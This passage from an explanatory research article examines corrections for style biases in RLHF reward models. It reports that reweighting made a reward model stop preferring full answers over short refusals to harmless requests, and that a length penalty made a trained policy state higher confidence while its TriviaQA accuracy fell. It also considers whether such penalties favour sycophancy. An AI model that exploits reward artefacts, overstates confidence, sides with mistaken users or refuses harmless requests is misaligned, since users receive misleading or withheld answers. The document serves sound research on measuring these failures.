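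Next they set a target for the loss to rise on easy comparisons, where the more elaborate answer is right, and fall on hard ones, where it is wrong. They calculated the smallest change in the training pairs' weights that should achieve this and trained a new reward model with the new weights. They swapped the labels on the 5% of pairs whose weight came out negative. A second version had 15 targets, one for each difficulty level in each of five kinds of prompt. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs.

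| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the model gained 14 points on hard comparisons and lost 14 on easy ones. It relied less on style, but it was no better at recognising the right answer when both answers had the same style.

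The average does not show a serious failure on harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse. The right answer to these is usually long and the wrong one is often a short refusal, so a correction for length can do the most harm where users need the longer answer. Accuracy on the easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96% to 52%. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a refusal less than half its length. The new weights had cut these pairs to about a quarter of their original influence and reversed 27% of them. Restoring their normal weights reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and kept the whole gain on hard comparisons.

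Using 15 targets almost eliminated this failure, but the model lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2. The targets came from RM-Bench, so a higher score on it is weak evidence of a general improvement. RewardBench 2 is more independent, though the researchers consulted it when choosing their settings.

Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The three-target weights also worked on smaller and larger Gemma models, with gains of 16 and 14 points on hard comparisons. On a Llama model the gain was only 3 points, so another developer might have to repeat the calculation.

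### When the pressure moves to another artefact

These corrections may replace one artefact with another. Suppose longer answers in the two-feature example also tend to have a more confident tone, with a correlation of 0.5, and tone is unrelated to quality. The raters reward length but ignore tone. Ordinary training gives tone a weight of zero, because length already explains why confident answers win slightly more often. If the developer adds, for each original pair, a tied pair whose answers differ only in length, the weight on length falls from 0.08 to 0.027 and the weight on tone rises to 0.027. The original labels still reflect the raters' preference for length, and the model now uses tone to predict part of it.

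Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift reward bias substitution and report a case in a trained policy. They used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork V2 reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
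| Chance that a right answer is stated more confidently than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and answer length would have thought the penalty had worked. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty probably caused the changes in both.

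It is less clear whether optimisation pressure "moved" to confidence. Expressions of doubt take up words, so any method of shortening answers might remove them, and a shorter answer leaves less room to work out a fact. Researchers could test this by instructing the original model to write 170-token answers. If its confidence rose and its accuracy fell as much as the corrected model's did, brevity alone would explain the result. The developer would still have a worse model, but would fix it by reducing the length penalty rather than adding a second correction for confidence.

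The theoretical part of the argument explains why tests of the reward model can miss the problem. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.3 for a long answer and 0.2 for a confident one, and that a correction removes the 0.3. On any fixed test set, the preference for length is gone and the one for confidence is the same as before. What happens next depends on the policy:

- One policy starts with equal numbers of long, cautious answers and short, confident ones. With β at 0.1, the best policy against the original reward gives the confident answer 27% of the time. Against the corrected reward, it does so 88% of the time, because the bonus for length no longer favours the cautious answers.
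- Another starts with every combination of length and tone equally often. The best policy is confident 88% of the time under either reward.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general result. They construct four starting policies for which the same reward model, correction and test set lead to four different outcomes. The first is a clean success. In the second and third, an untargeted artefact shifts, but quality improves only in the second. In the fourth, quality falls and no untargeted artefact shifts. No score computed on the test set can distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in it.

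They also retested a published method that adjusts reward scores to remove their correlation with length. Across five reward models on AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of that correlation fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But this figure pools answers across prompts, whereas best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers after the adjustment, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original correlation with length. When they used the adjusted scores to select answers, the length-corrected win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others. On a set of maths problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case.

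Penalising length could also make a model more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favour them. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish a clean success. In five, including two that the team retested, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported better policies but didn't track enough untargeted features, and the remaining 13 didn't measure policy quality. Most of the studies therefore can't rule out a substitution, though this doesn't mean that the corrections failed.

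### Correcting several features together

The obvious remedy is to correct several artefacts at once. In the example with length and tone, ties that vary both features independently leave tone with a weight of 0.012 instead of 0.027. The hotel ties varied all the irrelevant attributes together, and Bharadwaj and colleagues trained on edited pairs for length, jargon and vagueness in one run.

RRM goes further by discouraging any preference that is independent of the prompt, including a general liking for confident answers. That should leave fewer artefacts for a policy to exploit, although sycophancy could still be one of them. The team measured the trained policy's answer length and win rate, neither of which can show whether its answers became more sycophantic.

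The 15-target weights are only a partial answer. They distinguish between the kinds of prompt on which style should matter less, but all the targets concern the same style features. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that researchers still need to test a policy after correcting many features, and that a good result applies only to the features they measured.

### What to measure

Some researchers recommend testing the corrected reward on a policy and repeating the test with a starting policy from another model family. They also recommend reporting how the scale of the scores changed and tracking features the correction didn't target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

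After correcting a reward model for length, a developer could first test it on pairs of responses edited to differ in length, and compare its preference for the longer version with people's. The developer could then measure ordinary accuracy on new pairs that were not used to choose the correction. They should report accuracy separately for prompts that need a long answer, because an average can hide a large drop on one kind of prompt. The three-target weights, for example, barely changed the RM-Bench average, but accuracy on harmless requests collapsed.

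The developer then trains two policies from the same starting model, one against the original reward and one against the corrected reward. Using the same β for both may be unfair, because removing a feature can shrink the gaps between scores and so weaken the training. The developer can instead train each policy at several values of β and compare those that have moved equally far from the starting model. This shows whether the corrected policy is better only because it has moved less.

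People then compare answers from the original and corrected policies to new prompts, and the developer measures length, stated confidence, factual accuracy, agreement with mistaken users, and formatting. The corrected policy should write shorter answers only where the extra length was useless, and people should rate its answers at least as highly as the original's. If its confidence has risen without a matching rise in accuracy, the developer has to extend the correction to cover confidence and run the whole test again. Reading a large batch of the new answers together also gives the developer some chance of noticing a habit that nobody thought to measure.
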